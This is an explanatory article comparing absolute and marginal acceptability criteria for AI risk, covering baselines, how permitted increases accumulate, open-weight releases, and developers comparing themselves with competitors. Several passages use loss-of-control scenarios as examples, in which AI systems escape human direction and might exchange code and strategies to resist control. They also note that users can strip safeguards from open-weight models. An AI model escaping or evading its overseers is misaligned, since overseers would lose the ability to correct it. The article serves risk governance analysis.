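# Absolute and Marginal Acceptability Criteria for AI Risk

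## What absolute and marginal criteria are

Absolute and marginal acceptability criteria are two kinds of rule for deciding whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system is safe enough to build or release. Under an absolute criterion, a system is acceptable if total risk with it stays below a fixed limit. Under a marginal criterion, a system is acceptable if it raises risk by no more than a set amount over a stated baseline, which is the situation without the system. Both kinds are older than AI, and regulators in fields such as nuclear power and transport already use them. AI developers apply them mainly to severe harms, such as a biological attack or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

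The two rules can lead to opposite decisions about the same system. A model that adds a little to an already large risk can pass a marginal criterion but fail an absolute one, while a model that creates a modest risk where there was almost none can do the reverse. The outcome also depends on often unstated choices, especially what the baseline contains and whose risk the total includes.

### Risk

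Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm, following ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for safety standards. ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, defines risk more broadly as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, prioritize Guide 51 for advanced AI because the main aim there is to protect human life. Under the Guide 51 definition, benefits are not part of the risk but are considered afterwards, when someone decides how much risk is worth accepting.

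A full description of a risk pairs many levels of harm with their probabilities, for instance the chance of at least ten deaths and the chance of at least a thousand. A simpler description picks one harm and defines the risk as the probability that it happens within a stated period. That probability depends on the length of the period. A LessWrong post, *marginal risk is bs*, describes a hypothetical careless virology laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, which is about 11% over a year. Aviation regulators measure risk per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. For AI, Koessler and her co-authors suggest that twelve months may suit the business cycle, but they note that building a biological weapon can take several years, so a twelve-month window could miss it.

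### The two criteria as formulas

Let R be the total risk with the system in use, B the baseline risk, L the limit and d the permitted increase, all for the same harm over the same period. Then:

- Absolute criterion: R ≤ L
- Marginal criterion: R − B ≤ d

US aviation sets an absolute limit of one in a billion per flight-hour on the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. The UK nuclear regulator treats the risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Applying either rule doesn't require estimating what the risk would have been without the aircraft or the plant.

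Koessler and her co-authors call any limit on estimated risk a "risk threshold", and the example they give for AI is a marginal one. In it, the chance that cybercriminals do economic damage worth X with the help of an AI system may rise by at most Y percentage points. X fixes the severity and Y is the d of the formula. They generally prefer this form where AI worsens a risk that already exists, such as cyberattacks, over a limit on the total. They also insist on stating the increase in absolute terms, as a difference and not a ratio, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. (This sense of "absolute" has nothing to do with the absolute criterion. A marginal criterion can, and on their view should, have its permitted increase in absolute units.)

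Moving B to the other side gives R ≤ B + d, so a marginal criterion is also a limit on total risk, one that depends on the baseline. If the baseline never changes, B + d is a constant, and the two criteria differ only in how people chose the limit. But if people keep updating the baseline, the limit moves with it, and total risk can rise.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an absolute criterion limits risk to 2% a year and a marginal criterion permits an increase of 0.5 percentage points. An AI system could then meet both criteria, neither, or either one alone.

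| Absolute criterion (R ≤ 2%) | Marginal criterion (R − B ≤ 0.5 points) | Baseline B | Total R | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.2 points |
| Pass | Fail | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.9 points |
| Fail | Pass | 3.0% | 3.1% | 0.1 points |
| Fail | Fail | 1.8% | 3.0% | 1.2 points |

The baseline determines how the two criteria can disagree. At a baseline of 1.5%, B + d equals L and the verdicts always match. Below that point the marginal criterion is stricter, and above it the absolute criterion is. Once the baseline exceeds the limit, the absolute criterion can reject a system that would make everyone safer, such as one that lowered the risk from 3.0% to 2.5%.

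### One system or all systems together

"Absolute risk" has two meanings in this literature, and writers switch between them. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the total amount of risk, and much of the paper's argument concerns the total across all developers. But a footnote refers to the absolute risk associated with a model, which most naturally means the risk of one system. The LessWrong post is also concerned with the risk of a single system, and objects that marginal reasoning lets a developer avoid asking how likely its own system is to lead to millions of deaths.

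Whether a model passes can depend on whether the limit applies to each model alone or to all models together. Williams and colleagues imagine a model with a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event, in which an AI system escapes human direction, and note that two such models could double the probability. Under a hypothetical limit of 1.5%, each model would pass alone, but the two together would fail, with a combined risk of 1.99% if the two chances are independent. The combined risk could be higher, because escaped systems might make each other more dangerous.

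An activity can also fail a limit on one part of its risk but pass a limit on the total, if the total limit is higher. US rules for rocket launches used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. Koessler and colleagues recount that a single limit of 100 in a million for all three later replaced them. A launch with risks of 50, 10 and 10 in a million would have failed the old rule on debris but would pass the new one with a total of 70. The launch limits divide risk by cause rather than by system, but the arithmetic is the same. A limit that covers only part of the risk ought to be lower than a limit on the whole. This is hard to arrange for AI because nobody knows in advance how many systems will contribute to the total.

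In the formulas above, R is the risk from all systems together and from every other source of the same harm. Absolute and marginal risk are the same if nobody could cause the harm before the first system arrived. B is then zero, so R − B equals R, and R is that system's own risk. Loss of control is the usual example. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes such scenarios as having no baseline in the ordinary sense. This applies only to the first system, because a second system of the same kind has the first one in its baseline.

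### The baselines in use

At least six baselines are in circulation.

- No AI at all. The cyber-risk models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) cover five kinds of attack, among them phishing and ransomware. The modellers estimate the risk first on the assumption that attackers gain nothing significant from AI, and then on the assumption that every attacker in the scenario makes full use of it.
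- The tools of a past year, usually 2023. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, call this a "pre-AI" baseline. The label is loose, since people could already use chatbots in 2023.
- The developer's own previous model, which tells the developer what an upgrade adds.
- A competitor's model, typically one with similar abilities and weaker protections.
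- The best model available now. Alaga and Chen's "post-AI" baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already on offer, whoever made them.
- The human or process that the system replaces. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, start from an organisation that wants to swap an existing process for an AI system and needs to know that the swap adds no risk.

A fixed baseline stays tied to a past date or state, such as the tools of 2023, while a rolling baseline is updated to include everything released so far. The best model available now is a rolling baseline by definition, since it changes whenever a better model is released.

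The choice of baseline alone can determine whether a model passes a marginal criterion. Suppose the yearly probability of some attack is 1.0% with no AI, 1.1% with the tools of 2023, 1.7% with every model now available, and 1.8% once a new model is added. The new model's marginal risk is 0.8, 0.7 or 0.1 percentage points, depending on the baseline. If the permitted increase is 0.5 points, the model fails against the first two baselines and passes against today's models, even though the model and the total risk of 1.8% are the same in all three calculations.

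A statement that a model carries "low marginal risk" therefore means little unless the developer names the baseline. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' published safety policies and found them inconsistent about the baseline. Koessler and colleagues had raised the problem a year earlier, and added that even a baseline of current AI systems is ambiguous because it may or may not include the company's own systems.

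### Why marginal risk is usually easier to measure

Williams and colleagues give the standard reason for preferring to measure marginal risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, and there is little evidence from which to estimate their probability, but a comparison can still be meaningful when the probabilities on both sides are uncertain. Koessler and her co-authors add that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence about who might attempt an attack. No single party therefore has all the information needed to estimate total risk. Chen and colleagues encounter a related problem in ordinary business settings, where the correct answers needed to score the old process or the new one may be expensive to obtain, late or unknowable.

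Subtraction helps because whatever is the same with and without the system drops out. Suppose n groups a year attempt an attack. Without the model each succeeds with probability p₀, and with it p₁. Other sources that the model does not affect, such as state weapons programmes, contribute s. The expected number of successful attacks a year, which for small values is close to the probability of at least one, is then:

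- Baseline: B = s + n × p₀
- With the model: R = s + n × p₁
- Difference: R − B = n × (p₁ − p₀)

The term s no longer appears, so nobody needs to estimate it. The bracket now contains only the uplift, which is how much more likely a person is to succeed at a harmful task with a model than with the baseline tools. An experimenter can measure something close to it by giving one group of volunteers the model and another group only the baseline tools, then comparing their results on a safe stand-in for the task. For biological, chemical and cyber risks, the baseline is typically what people can find by searching the internet, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

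Marginal risk still depends on the number of attempts, n. If p₀ is 0.1% and p₁ is 0.3%, the uplift is 0.2 percentage points, so the model adds 0.02 expected attacks a year if there are ten attempts and 0.2 if there are a hundred. An uplift experiment would give the same result in both cases, but a limit of 0.05 additional expected attacks a year would permit only the first. The calculation also assumes that the model leaves n unchanged, although an easier route might tempt more people to try. An uplift study therefore supplies only part of a marginal risk estimate, and the rest has to come from incident records or expert judgement, as it would for an absolute estimate. For loss of control, a marginal criterion does not make estimation any easier, because there is no baseline risk to subtract.

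### From criteria to release decisions

Few developers make decisions by calculating R. They use safety frameworks, which are published policies on how a developer assesses severe risks and which safeguards it then requires. The first appeared in late 2023, and Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with one by October 2025. Safeguards are measures that make harm less likely, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts and protecting the model from theft.

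Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that call for stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to guide a novice through making a known chemical weapon. Koessler and her co-authors recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because tests of ability are more dependable than estimates of risk, and use risk thresholds to help set them. A company would first decide how much risk is too much, then map how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and use that map to work out the level of ability at which risk would exceed the limit. It would choose between an absolute and a marginal criterion in the first step. The wording of a capability threshold can also make it marginal. For example, a threshold defined as significant help beyond existing tools is marginal, with those tools as the baseline. The Frontier Model Forum's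 *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, reports that developers take varied approaches to that baseline and treats the matter as an open question.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, need separate treatment under either criterion. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) stresses that users can remove such a model's protections with a small amount of further training, and that its developer can neither see what they do with it nor take it back. R for an open-weight model therefore has to be the risk after someone has removed the safeguards. The paper accepts the marginal argument in its simplest form, that a model which only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get adds very little risk, but notes that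 most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with a baseline. Because nobody can recall the weights, an open-weight model is part of every rolling baseline from the day of its release.

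## How permitted increases add up when the baseline moves

Under a rolling baseline, each new system becomes part of the baseline for judging the next one. The marginal criterion limits the size of each increase in risk but not the number of increases, so total risk can keep growing even if every developer complies.

### The arithmetic

Let R₀ be the yearly risk before any release, R₁ the total after the first release, R₂ the total after the second, and so on. The baseline for the second release is R₁, the baseline for the third is R₂, and the criterion R − B ≤ d applies afresh each time:

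- First release: R₁ − R₀ ≤ d
- Second release: R₂ − R₁ ≤ d
- Release n: Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁ ≤ d

Adding these lines cancels the totals in between and leaves Rₙ − R₀ ≤ n × d, so n releases can raise the total by up to n × d. If the rule instead lets each release raise the total by up to a fraction r of its current value, n releases can multiply it by up to (1 + r)ⁿ.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the yearly risk of some catastrophe starts at 2 in 100,000, that each release may add 1 in 100,000, and that society would accept at most 10 in 100,000. If every release uses its full allowance, the eighth brings the total to the limit and the ninth exceeds it. The ninth adds no more risk than the first did, so it passes the same marginal test. The table applies three rules to this series, assuming for each release that all the earlier ones went ahead.

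| Release | Total risk (per 100,000 a year) | Marginal, rolling baseline | Marginal, fixed baseline of 2 | Absolute limit of 10 on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3 | Pass (adds 1) | Pass (1 above) | Pass |
| 2nd | 4 | Pass (adds 1) | Fail (2 above) | Pass |
| 8th | 10 | Pass (adds 1) | Fail (8 above) | Pass |
| 9th | 11 | Pass (adds 1) | Fail (9 above) | Fail |

With the fixed baseline, the total may never exceed 3 in 100,000. The first release uses up the allowance, so the second fails. A regulator who found this too strict could permit an increase of 8 in 100,000 over the fixed baseline, which would give the same verdicts as the absolute limit. Changing d has a much weaker effect under the rolling baseline. If d is halved, it takes sixteen releases to reach the absolute limit instead of eight, but the total still has no ceiling.

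Under a percentage rule, the permitted increase grows with the total risk. At 10% per release, the rule looks stricter at first, because the first release in the same series may add only 0.2 in 100,000, but the total doubles about every seven releases. The seventeenth release takes the risk over the limit, and after twenty the risk is about 6.7 times its starting level, or 13.5 in 100,000. This compounding is another reason to state increases in absolute units, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, although absolute increases still add up.

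*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, from the University of California, Berkeley, warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in overall AI risk. Under a percentage rule, this growth follows directly from the formula. Under a fixed allowance, the total grows linearly with the number of releases, but it can still grow exponentially over time if the number of releases does. If one model comes out in the first year, two in the second, four in the third and eight in the fourth, the series above exceeds its limit early in the fourth year.

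### How the real total could differ

The product n × d is the most that n compliant releases could add, and the actual increase may be smaller. Many models add nothing to a given risk, and a model that adds much less than the allowance uses up little of the room below the limit.

The total can also rise faster than n × d because not everyone follows the rule. The Frontier Model Forum points out that irresponsible actors might release risky models and shift the baseline for everyone. If one such release raised the total in the example from 2 to 7 in 100,000, a rolling baseline would reset to 7, and three compliant releases would then be enough to reach the limit.

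The increases need not be equal, either. One argument in the LessWrong discussion of *marginal risk is bs* is that with three to ten leading developers, the marginal risk from any one of them should be only three to ten times lower than the total. A commenter disagrees, using an example in which three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building an artificial superintelligence able to kill everyone. The first such system determines the outcome, and it has a 10% chance of being safe enough. On these assumptions, the chance of catastrophe is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two, and 89.3% with three. The third adds about 3 percentage points, roughly one-thirtieth of the total. Since the developers are interchangeable, each can correctly say that it adds only about 3 points to the risk from the other two. A marginal criterion can therefore be easiest to pass when the total risk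 is already very high.

Measurement error also lets risk accumulate under a rolling baseline, because a rule of "no detectable increase" permits any step too small for the tests to detect. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* asks evaluators to identify, at a minimum, "substantial" increases in marginal risk, which it defines as increases greater than detectable. Suppose a trial cannot reliably detect a difference of less than 5 percentage points in how often volunteers succeed at a task, and each new model raises the success rate by 4 points. Developers who compare each model with its predecessor would find no increase five times in a row, although the fifth model is 20 points above the original tools. Comparing with the original tools would reveal the increase at the second model, which is 8 points above them. The paper recommends larger samples where the range of uncertainty overlaps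 the threshold, which would make the undetected steps smaller but would not eliminate them.

Developers can also divide an upgrade into parts. If the permitted increase is 1 in 100,000, an upgrade that adds 3 in 100,000 fails, but three updates that add 1 in 100,000 each will pass if the developer compares each with the version before it. This can happen unintentionally, since developers often update their models in small steps. Dividing the upgrade makes no difference if the baseline is fixed.

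### Warnings about post-AI baselines

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes the same process in terms of the baseline developers use. With a pre-AI baseline, a developer counts all the risk a model adds beyond pre-AI tools, but with a post-AI baseline it counts only the risk added beyond existing AI models. Alaga and Chen are concerned about a shift from pre-AI to post-AI baselines, because each model could then appear incrementally safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable.

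Some definitions of marginal risk include a post-AI baseline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the science, defines the marginal risk of an open-weight model as how much its release increases societal risk beyond that already posed by existing models or other technologies. Anyone who applies this definition is using a rolling baseline, even if they didn't intend to. The report also says that small increases in marginal risk can add up to substantial increases in overall risk.

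The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "risk creep" for a series of models that each stay below the threshold for adding something new but together increase risk significantly. It sees this as the drawback of marginal assessment, which has the advantage of letting developers respond as circumstances change. Its alternative is a static historical baseline, which developers would set at one point in time, such as 2023, and never adjust. A developer can also combine the two by measuring marginal risk over a static baseline. In a 2025 survey of its members' policies, the Forum found that Anthropic did this when assessing a model's risk before safeguards.

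Ziosi and colleagues contrast AI with mature safety-critical industries, most of which judge systems against a stable baseline. They worry that differences between developers' baselines could further hide the accumulation, because increases measured from different starting points can't be meaningfully added. For example, one company might report its increase over web search and another its increase over its own last model.

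All of these works argue about what a rule would permit. They give good reason to think that a rolling baseline cannot limit total risk, since that follows from arithmetic, but weaker reason to think that total risk has risen by any particular amount.

### Why the movement is mostly one way

Accumulation is more worrying with open-weight models because nobody can recall them to undo it. Tse and colleagues add that once a skilled team has stripped out a model's safeguards and republished it, people without such skills can download and run the unsafe version. If the original developer fixes a flaw, the fix reaches only those who choose to install it. Under their proposed framework, a developer suspends a release that crosses a "red line", an outcome the framework treats as unacceptable. If the developer discovers the problem only after the weights are out, the remaining options are measures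 in the wider world to limit the damage.

The risk from an open-weight model can increase after its release, so a rolling baseline can rise even when no new model is released. People can train the model further, connect it to new tools or combine it with other models, and all of this becomes easier as computing power gets cheaper. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* therefore advises setting thresholds with enough margin to allow for cheaper and wider access to these methods.

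Someone who has used a model to work out a dangerous procedure still knows it if the model is withdrawn, and other developers can reproduce an ability once they know it is possible. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks, so withdrawing a closed model may remove an ability only for a short time.

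Safeguards are somewhat different, because a developer that drops one could restore it. But a marginal criterion gives it no reason to do so, since the criterion applies only to new increases in risk and never requires anyone to reverse an old one. Once the weaker protection is part of the baseline, keeping it counts as adding no risk, while restoring the safeguard still costs money and may drive away customers. Other developers may then drop the same safeguard on the grounds that a rival already has. Something similar can happen when US regulators clear a medical device because it resembles an earlier one, which they cleared because it resembled one before that.

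The baseline might rise even before competitors release new systems. Koessler and colleagues ask whether developers should include competitors' expected releases in their risk estimates, and warn that if developers do this, each company could behave recklessly because it assumes the others will.

### What can lower a baseline

Better defences reduce the harm that people can do with or without a given model. Tse and colleagues mention stronger cybersecurity, public education about misinformation, and mandatory checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA, which would make it harder to order the ingredients of a pathogen. They add that open-weight models can also help, because defenders can adapt them and run them on their own machines. They think the net effect on risk depends on whether defences spread faster than the models improve and reach attackers.

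A rolling baseline limits how much of a safety improvement a single release can undo. Suppose DNA checks cut the total risk from 8 to 4 in 100,000. Under a rolling baseline with a permitted increase of 1, the next release could raise the risk only to 5. Under an absolute limit of 10, a single release could raise it to 10, which is higher than before the checks. Tse and colleagues accept this kind of trade because, on their account, whether a model exceeds the threshold depends on how well the society receiving it can absorb the harm. The rolling baseline's protection is temporary, though, since six releases at the full allowance would also take the total from 4 to 10.

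Developers can also withdraw hosted models, which users can reach only through the developers' servers. This is why *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* says that evaluators should not compare a model only with other available models, especially when its developer plans to release the weights. If a hosted model has raised the risk from 2 to 8 in 100,000, and an open-weight model of similar ability would raise it to 8.5, the open-weight release adds just 0.5 to a baseline that includes the hosted model. Before that release, the hosted model's developer could bring the risk back to about 2 by switching its model off. Afterwards, switching it off might reduce the risk only to 8, because attackers would use the open-weight model instead. The marginal figure of 0.5 does not include the loss of the option to return to about 2.

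The same paper warns that a new model, whether hosted or open-weight, can look acceptable beside existing models and still be dangerous, because models without sufficient safeguards are already widespread. It objects in particular to letting a developer justify each open-weight release by comparing it with the previous one, which it calls a slippery slope. For open-weight models, it suggests a limit well short of human expert ability, for example about halfway to it. That limit does not move when someone else releases a better model.

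### The defects of the alternatives

A fixed baseline stops the drift, but it becomes less relevant to a developer's decision over time, because refusing to release a model in 2026 does not restore the conditions of 2023. In the worked series, suppose a developer not bound by the rule makes the second release, bringing the total to 4 in 100,000 against a permitted maximum of 3. From then on, a release fails even if it adds no risk or lowers the total to 3.5. The Frontier Model Forum also notes that threats change over time, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI. If cheaper laboratory equipment raised the risk of a biological attack, a comparison with the total risk of 2023 would count that rise against the next AI model.

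The Forum also argues that a static standard could handicap a developer whose rivals use weaker safeguards, and that developers could not sustain it without industry-wide or international standards. The Forum represents companies that would bear the cost of such a standard, but its argument has some force. If a careful developer holds back while others do not, total risk may rise almost as much as it would have anyway.

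Evidence about a fixed baseline also gets older. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* estimates the risk without language models largely from historical frequencies and incident reports, which experts review. This works while most of the record comes from a time before attackers used AI. As attackers adopt AI, researchers can learn less from new incidents about what would have happened without it, and the no-AI baseline relies more on old data and judgement.

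A fixed baseline doesn't always limit the total, either. The table above compares the fixed baseline with total risk when all earlier releases are in place, but developers more often test one model at a time. This makes little difference if each model improves on the last, because the newest can do everything its predecessors could, so comparing it with the tools of 2023 shows the whole increase. But if nine models are separate sources of risk, as they might be for loss of control, each adds 1 in 100,000 when tested alone against the 2023 baseline, so all nine pass even though the total risk reaches 11 in 100,000.

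An absolute limit on each system has the same weakness. If N independent systems are each allowed a small risk of up to l, the total can reach about R₀ + N × l, which is the accumulation formula with l in place of d. The total therefore depends on the number of systems as much as on the limit for each. Williams and colleagues imagine models that each have a 1% chance of a loss-of-control event. Ten such models would together have a 9.6% chance of at least one such event if they were independent, even though each would pass a limit of 1.5% per model.

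Only a limit on all systems together bounds the total risk, and it is difficult to apply. Someone has to estimate the total, which assessing marginal risk avoids, and divide the permitted risk among releases. In the worked series, the first eight releases use all of the permitted risk and leave none for the ninth, although all nine add the same amount. This rewards whoever releases first and would encourage developers to hurry.

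### Proposals for tracking the total

Alaga and Chen leave developers free to use post-AI baselines but recommend that they make clear which baseline they are using, become more transparent about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it is unacceptably high. The first recommendation would at least let outsiders notice when a developer switches baselines. The last is much more demanding, because it requires an estimate of aggregate risk and a view of how much is too much, which brings back an absolute criterion. In addition, no single developer can reduce a total that comes mostly from others.

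The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers commit to standards at least as strict as the current industry norm, and share enough information about their safeguards for others to judge them. This would stop any one company from falling below the norm. But the norm is a rolling baseline, so if it became less strict, the commitment would too.

Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether cumulative trends in capability have changed the right threshold for release. Another part of their framework works against this by adjusting the effort of evaluation to how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them gets the most intensive testing and outside audits, while one well below them gets a simplified evaluation. A model that would receive the full set of tests today could receive the simplified evaluation in two years, with the same abilities,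 because the leading models had improved. The framework's red lines do not depend on that comparison and would still apply, but only if the simplified evaluation was thorough enough to detect that a model had crossed one.

Ziosi and colleagues list measuring accumulated risk across the industry as an open problem. They classify it as a failure of implementation rather than a lack of scientific consensus, and assign it to developers, researchers, outside evaluators, standards bodies and intergovernmental organisations. A two-part criterion, which limits both the total and each increase, would also need a solution to that problem. In the worked series, it would accept the first eight releases and reject the ninth. It would also reject any single release that added more than 1 in 100,000, even if the total was far below the limit.

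## When each developer compares itself with the others

A developer that uses a competitor's model as its baseline may conclude that it can weaken its own safeguards because the competitor's are already weaker. If people who want to cause harm can get equally good help elsewhere, the developer's refusals may only send them there, while it still pays for the safeguards and loses some legitimate customers to false alarms. This reasoning has some appeal, but every developer can apply it to the others.

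### The case for looking at competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, gives the fullest version of the argument. It describes a collective action problem in which catastrophic risk depends on what many developers do, and none of them can keep it low alone. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. The company now argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. As of July 2026, Anthropic thought this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

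Holden Karnofsky (2026) explains the thinking further in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He led the rewriting of the policy at Anthropic but presents the views as his own. He believes that securing models against theft by states would require a pause, possibly of years, and that some companies close behind the leaders would see the pause as an opportunity. In the political climate of February 2026, he expected that a company that stopped alone would look deluded and that its rivals would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also suggests that a developer can argue for regulation more credibly while it is ahead, much as the leader in a race is the most credible party to offer a draw.

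Much of his case depends on what he calls a "grey zone", in which a developer can no longer show that a model's risk is low but also can't convince others that it is high. Anthropic strengthened its protections against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after considerable work including a randomized trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks outsiders would mostly see a pause in this zone as crying wolf. He accepts that a lone pause could be right in some future circumstances, but has very low confidence that anyone at the company could specify them in advance.

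In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), Williams and Freund agree that the collective action problem is real, and on balance they prefer an honest statement of the constraints to a promise the company would not keep. But they are more hopeful about what a pause could achieve. They think it would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted action on the collective problem. The two sides predict different reactions from governments and rivals, and neither offers much evidence.

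### When a rival's model is a real substitute

The argument about safeguards is separate from the argument about pauses. It depends on whether a would-be attacker can use the rival's model instead. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in London, set out three conditions that must all hold for misuse risk to stay the same when a company lowers its safeguards to the level of an equally capable competitor.

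- Awareness. Attackers have to know that the competitor's model can help them. They may not, since information about dangerous abilities is not always public, and they may instead try whichever model is best known.
- Low switching costs. Attackers have to be able to move to the competitor's model with little trouble. This is usually easy, but an open-weight model may need computing power and technical skill that a hosted chatbot does not.
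- No complementarity. Using both models together must give attackers no advantage over using one. Williams and colleagues consider this the least likely of the conditions to hold.

Suppose that 100 people a year attempt some attack, and that each has a 0.1% chance of success without AI help and a 0.3% chance with it. One company offers an unguarded model, but only 60 of the 100 know about it and can use it. If a second company's safeguards work, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.22 a year. If the second company removes them, all 100 people get help and the number rises to 0.30. The safeguards therefore prevent 0.08 successful attacks a year, compared with 0.20 if the unguarded model didn't exist. They would be worthless only if all 100 people could use the unguarded model just as easily.

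A model can be more dangerous when a competitor's is already available, because the two may complement each other. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, found that combinations of models enabled misuse at much higher rates than the individual models did. In the invented example, suppose everyone can use both models, and that either one alone raises the chance of success to 0.3% but the two together raise it to 0.8%. The first release then adds 0.2 expected attacks a year and the second adds 0.5. If the second developer assumed its model merely duplicated the first, it would wrongly expect the rival's model to reduce the risk added by its own release, when it actually increases that risk.

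To make the comparison, a developer must also judge what a rival's model can do, how well the rival's safeguards work, and whether lowering its own would increase total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not yet determined whether even its own model had definitely crossed the threshold for stronger protections. Rivals' published results may be incomplete or exaggerated, and companies keep some safeguards confidential. If a developer overestimates a rival's model or underestimates the rival's safeguards, weakening its own safeguards will seem less harmful than it is, and commercial pressure encourages both mistakes.

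Karnofsky acknowledges that developers know little about each other. He gives this as a reason for Anthropic not to promise that it will pause whenever it lacks evidence that competitors are taking some precaution, because the promise could commit it to something very burdensome that nobody thinks is a good idea. This lack of knowledge is at least as good a reason for a developer not to relax a safeguard based on a comparison with its competitors.

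### Harms that grow with each deployment

An attacker may need only one source of help, so a second source can be redundant. Accidents are different, because a chatbot that gives someone dangerous medical advice can harm that person even if another company's chatbot is just as bad. Williams and colleagues expect such harms, including psychological harm and assistance with suicide, to increase with the number of people who use poorly guarded models.

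Suppose an unguarded chatbot seriously harms one user in a million each year and a guarded one harms one in ten million. Two companies have 50 million users each, and only one has safeguards. Together they harm about 55 people a year. If the guarded company removes its safeguards because its rival has none, the number rises to 100, even though the two products are now equally safe. As long as users stay where they are, the 45 additional people are harmed regardless of what the rival does. Users moving from one unguarded chatbot to another would not change the total, so the relevant quantity is the number of people exposed to the risk across the whole market.

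Loss of control also gets more likely with each additional system deployed. When the risks are small and independent, the total is close to their sum, as it was for the models with a 1% chance each. Williams and colleagues add that escaped systems might exchange code and strategies, which would make them harder to control. When each system's risk is very large, later developers can add little to the total because a catastrophe is already likely.

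### How the order of arrival changes the answer

The three-developer example from the LessWrong discussion is an extreme case of this. Each developer has an independent 80% chance of building a superintelligence, which would have a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe. The example assumes that each developer is equally likely to build one first, and that a safe first system would prevent dangerous later ones. With n developers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.2ⁿ, so the chance of catastrophe is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ).

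| Developers | Chance that at least one succeeds | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 72.0% | 72.0 points |
| 2 | 96.0% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.3% | 2.9 points |
| 4 | 99.8% | 89.9% | 0.6 points |

The same company would add 72 points if it joined first and 2.9 if it joined third, even with identical staff, methods and chance of building a safe system. The increase depends on the order of joining as well as on the company. Under a marginal criterion with a permitted increase of 5 points, the company would fail if it joined first and pass if it joined third.

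If all three developers are already at work and each claims only the last developer's 2.9 points, the claims add up to 8.6 points, which leaves more than 80 of the 89.3 points unattributed. Another method, which game theorists call the Shapley value, is to average each developer's contribution over every possible order of arrival. That gives each developer 29.8 points, and the three shares add up to the total. These shares are a way of dividing responsibility, but 2.9 points is the correct estimate of how much the risk would fall if one developer stopped and the other two carried on as before.

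These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions, and the commenter who proposed them called the example oversimplified. If the developers all use similar technology, they may succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, either all of them build a superintelligence or none does. The chance of catastrophe is then 72% however many developers there are, so the second and third add no risk. But if additional competitors make everyone hurry and take more risks, the third could add much more than 2.9 percentage points.

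The example also gives every developer the same chance of building a safe system, which excludes the main reason safety-minded companies give for taking part. Another participant in the discussion made this point, saying that people who do such work believe their involvement improves the odds, and don't justify it by claiming to add only a little risk.

To include that belief in the example, suppose that one of the three developers has a 30% chance of making its system safe, while the other two still have 10%. With all three at work, the chance of catastrophe is 82.7%. If the careful developer drops out, the chance rises to 86.4%, so withdrawing alone makes things worse. This is a simplified version of Anthropic's argument, and it works on these assumptions. But modest competitive pressure is enough to reverse the result. If the careful developer's presence makes the other two rush, and their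 chance of building a safe system falls from 10% to 4%, the chance of catastrophe with all three is 86.6%, slightly higher than the 86.4% without the careful developer.

### Whether a small share is an excuse

David Krueger, the AI researcher who wrote the LessWrong post about the careless virology laboratory, objects to marginal reasoning on moral grounds as well. He thinks the laboratory's conduct would obviously not become acceptable if the laboratory learned that another one was equally careless. "Everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a fair excuse, but he doubts that many people would accept it from someone who was putting everyone's lives at risk. He also considers the reasoning anti-cooperative, because developers ought to be coordinating to avoid building dangerous systems, and a norm of marginal comparison makes their failure to do so seem normal.

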